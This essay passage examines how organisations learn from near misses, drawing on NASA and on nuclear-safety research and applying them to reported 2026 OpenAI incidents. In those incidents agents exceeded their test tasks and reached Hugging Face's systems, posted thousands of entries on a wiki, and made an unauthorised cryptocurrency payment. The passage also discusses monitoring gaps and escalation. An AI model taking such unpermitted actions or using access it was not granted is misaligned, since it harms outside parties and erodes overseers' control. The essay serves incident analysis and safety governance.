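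*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments in which students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings after a near miss and a success, and clearly different ones after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices because the situation felt safer to them, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

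Some reassurance is reasonable, because escaping harm once is weak evidence that the danger is small. Suppose the robot company gives equal probability to two collision rates for stops on the fire station's driveway, one in 10 and one in 100. After one harmless stop, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. The company has hardly any reason to feel safer, and it now knows that its robots stop there.

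*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimate later dangers when they regard near misses as disasters that did not occur, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA in which people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

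Participants in the experiments rated an imaginary manager rather than running a fleet, but the NASA staff who took part knew about real risks and still made the mistake. Makers of autonomous systems have one advantage, because logs record near misses that nobody would have reported. Somebody still has to decide what to search the logs for, since a search for collisions would not have found the robot on the driveway.

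### How lessons fade

An organisation can forget what it learned from a surprise. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA hired more safety staff, raised their status and strengthened its procedures. UT News' *On Challenger anniversary we need to remember lessons* (2016) recounts that these lessons gradually faded as deadlines became more important, and managers again came to see potential problems as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In *System Effects*, she explains that each decision to continue launching made sense to the people who made it.

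The launch study's estimate implies a similar loss. If an organisation each year keeps 89% of what it still remembers from a failure, it has about 14% left after 17 years, the time between the two shuttle disasters. The true rate is uncertain, but even slow forgetting causes a large loss over many years. The owner of a change should therefore repeat the check every year, and new staff should see the recording of the event that led to the rule.

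Vaughan also points out that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was still experimental. Roberto (2013), a management scholar, thinks that calling the flights routine encouraged an obsession with schedules and made people forget how much they did not know. A company that describes its product as finished could make the same mistake.

### A warning at OpenAI

In July 2026, during internal tests at OpenAI, AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and affected the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One OpenAI team had seen an early sign more than a month before. Readers can trace what happened to that warning in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

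| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes agents doing things that the tests did not allow |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after a fault in an internal service; the leaders handling it do not know what the earlier observations mean |
| By 8 July | Staff have repaired the service and resumed the tests, and the behaviour returns |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a security incident |
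| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the incident at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI opened the security incident on 5 July, about six weeks after the first observation. The people who dealt with the fault repaired the service without understanding the behaviour behind it, so it came back within days. Hugging Face had gone public three days before the alert at OpenAI.

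OpenAI says that some early signs should have led to an earlier response, but adds that this is "with the benefit of hindsight". In May, the team may have had difficulty telling which signs mattered, because staff who test new models see many odd things. If they recorded 300 that spring, sending every one to the security leaders would have made the important one hard to spot. A narrower rule would have been more practical, such as reporting any case in which an agent crosses a boundary, even if it does no damage.

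OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already included procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents. OpenAI also had programs that monitor its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests.

After the incident, OpenAI set clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They therefore have to justify continuing, and Knight's technicians would have needed such a rule. But the 30 minutes start with an alert, and in May the warning came from people, so the escalation rules matter more for that failure.

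OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitor's ability to recognise such behaviour. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the people who adjusted the monitor had not seen. OpenAI could also check how its staff pass on warnings by giving one team an ambiguous sign like the one in the incident and measuring how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop a test.

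### Publishing the incidents

Other companies could learn from the incident only if OpenAI told them what had happened. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes a similar request for details from Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day.

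Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI's report contained essentially nothing about how its employees had reasoned. This is a large omission, because readers who want to learn from the organisation's mistakes need to know what the team in May thought it was seeing, whom it told, and what those people did next. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these practices.

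A second case became public in early September, when outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed this the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. In OpenAI's view, the Hugging Face incident had security consequences for another company, while the wiki posts looked like a research finding.

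OpenAI announced a reporting framework on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee may flag a suspected case, and that employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI intends to publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, take longer. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can decide not to publish a case.

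OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for such reports. The Next Web replied that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and certain other serious harms within fifteen. The code would cover only some of the cases, because much of what OpenAI now publishes concerns incidents that did no serious harm. Reports of these incidents are useful for the same reason as reports of other near misses.

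*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The four that OpenAI published last all happened in June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI found out in September.

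Critics object to the delays, which include both the time taken to discover an incident and the time then taken to publish it. At least nine weeks passed between that payment and its discovery, and a promise to publish within six business days does not speed up discovery. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations, which could. To check, outsiders would need to know when each incident happened and when the company discovered it.

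The number of published cases can't show whether the agents are getting worse, because it also depends on how much a company searches its logs. OpenAI would have to publish how many runs it searched, and how, before anyone could calculate an incident rate.

### Whether complex organisations can learn

Two schools of thought disagree about how much organisational changes can achieve. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and events follow each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. He added that unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while fast-moving events call for strict central control, and that an organisation can't easily have both.

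In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the control of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous near misses from which the organisations had often learned little, although their record looked excellent from outside because there had been no accidental nuclear war. People who feared blame had reasons to hide mistakes, and leaders had reasons to treat a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked.

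Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion in the 1980s after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. They called these high-reliability organisations because such organisations did dangerous work with very few accidents. Staff trained constantly, reported small errors and expected things to go wrong. The organisations also dealt with Perrow's dilemma by letting authority move between ranks. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing.

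The two sides are partly answering different questions. Perrow argued that accidents cannot fall to zero, while the Berkeley researchers asked how some organisations keep them so rare, so a low accident rate is compatible with both views. The disagreement that matters for a company is over whether people will report bad news and managers will act on it. Sagan thought self-interest usually prevents this, but the Berkeley group had seen organisations where it did not.

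The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so other organisations may have had the same habits and still had accidents. Sagan worked from secret near misses, which are easier to find in an archive than the dangers that good practice prevented. NASA's history supports him, since the agency learned after Challenger and then forgot. Airlines are a better example for the optimists. Their accident rate is very low, and Desai names them as an industry that has learned from its failures. However, Bennett and Snyder list a study of airlines among those that use the doubtful method.

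OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits Sagan's account in some respects. A warning stayed with one team, and outsiders published the wiki case first. It is less clear that the incidents were accidents of Perrow's kind, because Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of them. If so, those were ordinary failures that an organisation can learn to avoid.

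The conditions that helped the Berkeley organisations are also rarer among AI developers. A carrier's crew repeats the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI company may replace its main model several times a year. An AI company can easily copy the sailor's right to stop a landing, but it will find it harder to copy years of practice with the same equipment. It can, however, add delays, limits and separate backups to make its system less like the ones Perrow worried about, so that one fault is less likely to spread before anyone understands it.

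### Learning from the public

Many software companies regard frequent releases as their main way of learning. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) makes this case for AI models, because some failures appear only when very many people use a model for things that no tester imagined. OpenAI used AI models to search past conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for signs that the user was becoming frustrated or upset. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet. The program deleted entire rows, and the user complained of losing everything.

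The example also shows why people object. OpenAI learned something useful, but the user lost the data and had not volunteered for an experiment. In a medical trial, participants consent, and an independent committee can stop the trial if it does harm. People who buy a product seldom have these protections, and bystanders like Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests, have even fewer.

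Part of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof before a release. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused it of "rewriting history" about its cautious 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model. He thought the company's new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence may not exist for a new kind of system until it has harmed somebody.

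Keeping a model inside the company does not ensure that it affects no one outside. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the July incident, yet the model affected a company that was not even a customer. Long private testing would also miss some faults, as Sheahan argues, and would delay benefits such as fewer injuries from Waymo's cars. The decision to release early should depend more on who would be harmed by a failure and whether they could avoid or reverse the harm. By that standard, early release is much easier to defend for a writing tool than for a car or an agent that can reach other people's systems.

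A company also learns from frequent releases only if it finds out what went wrong. If it releases a new version every two weeks but needs nine weeks to discover a serious failure, it will have released four more versions by then, perhaps all with the same fault. It is then releasing faster than it learns, which is the simplest form of the strategic agility gap. The company can search for failures more quickly, or it can slow down. After July, OpenAI did some of both. It expanded its monitoring, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run.
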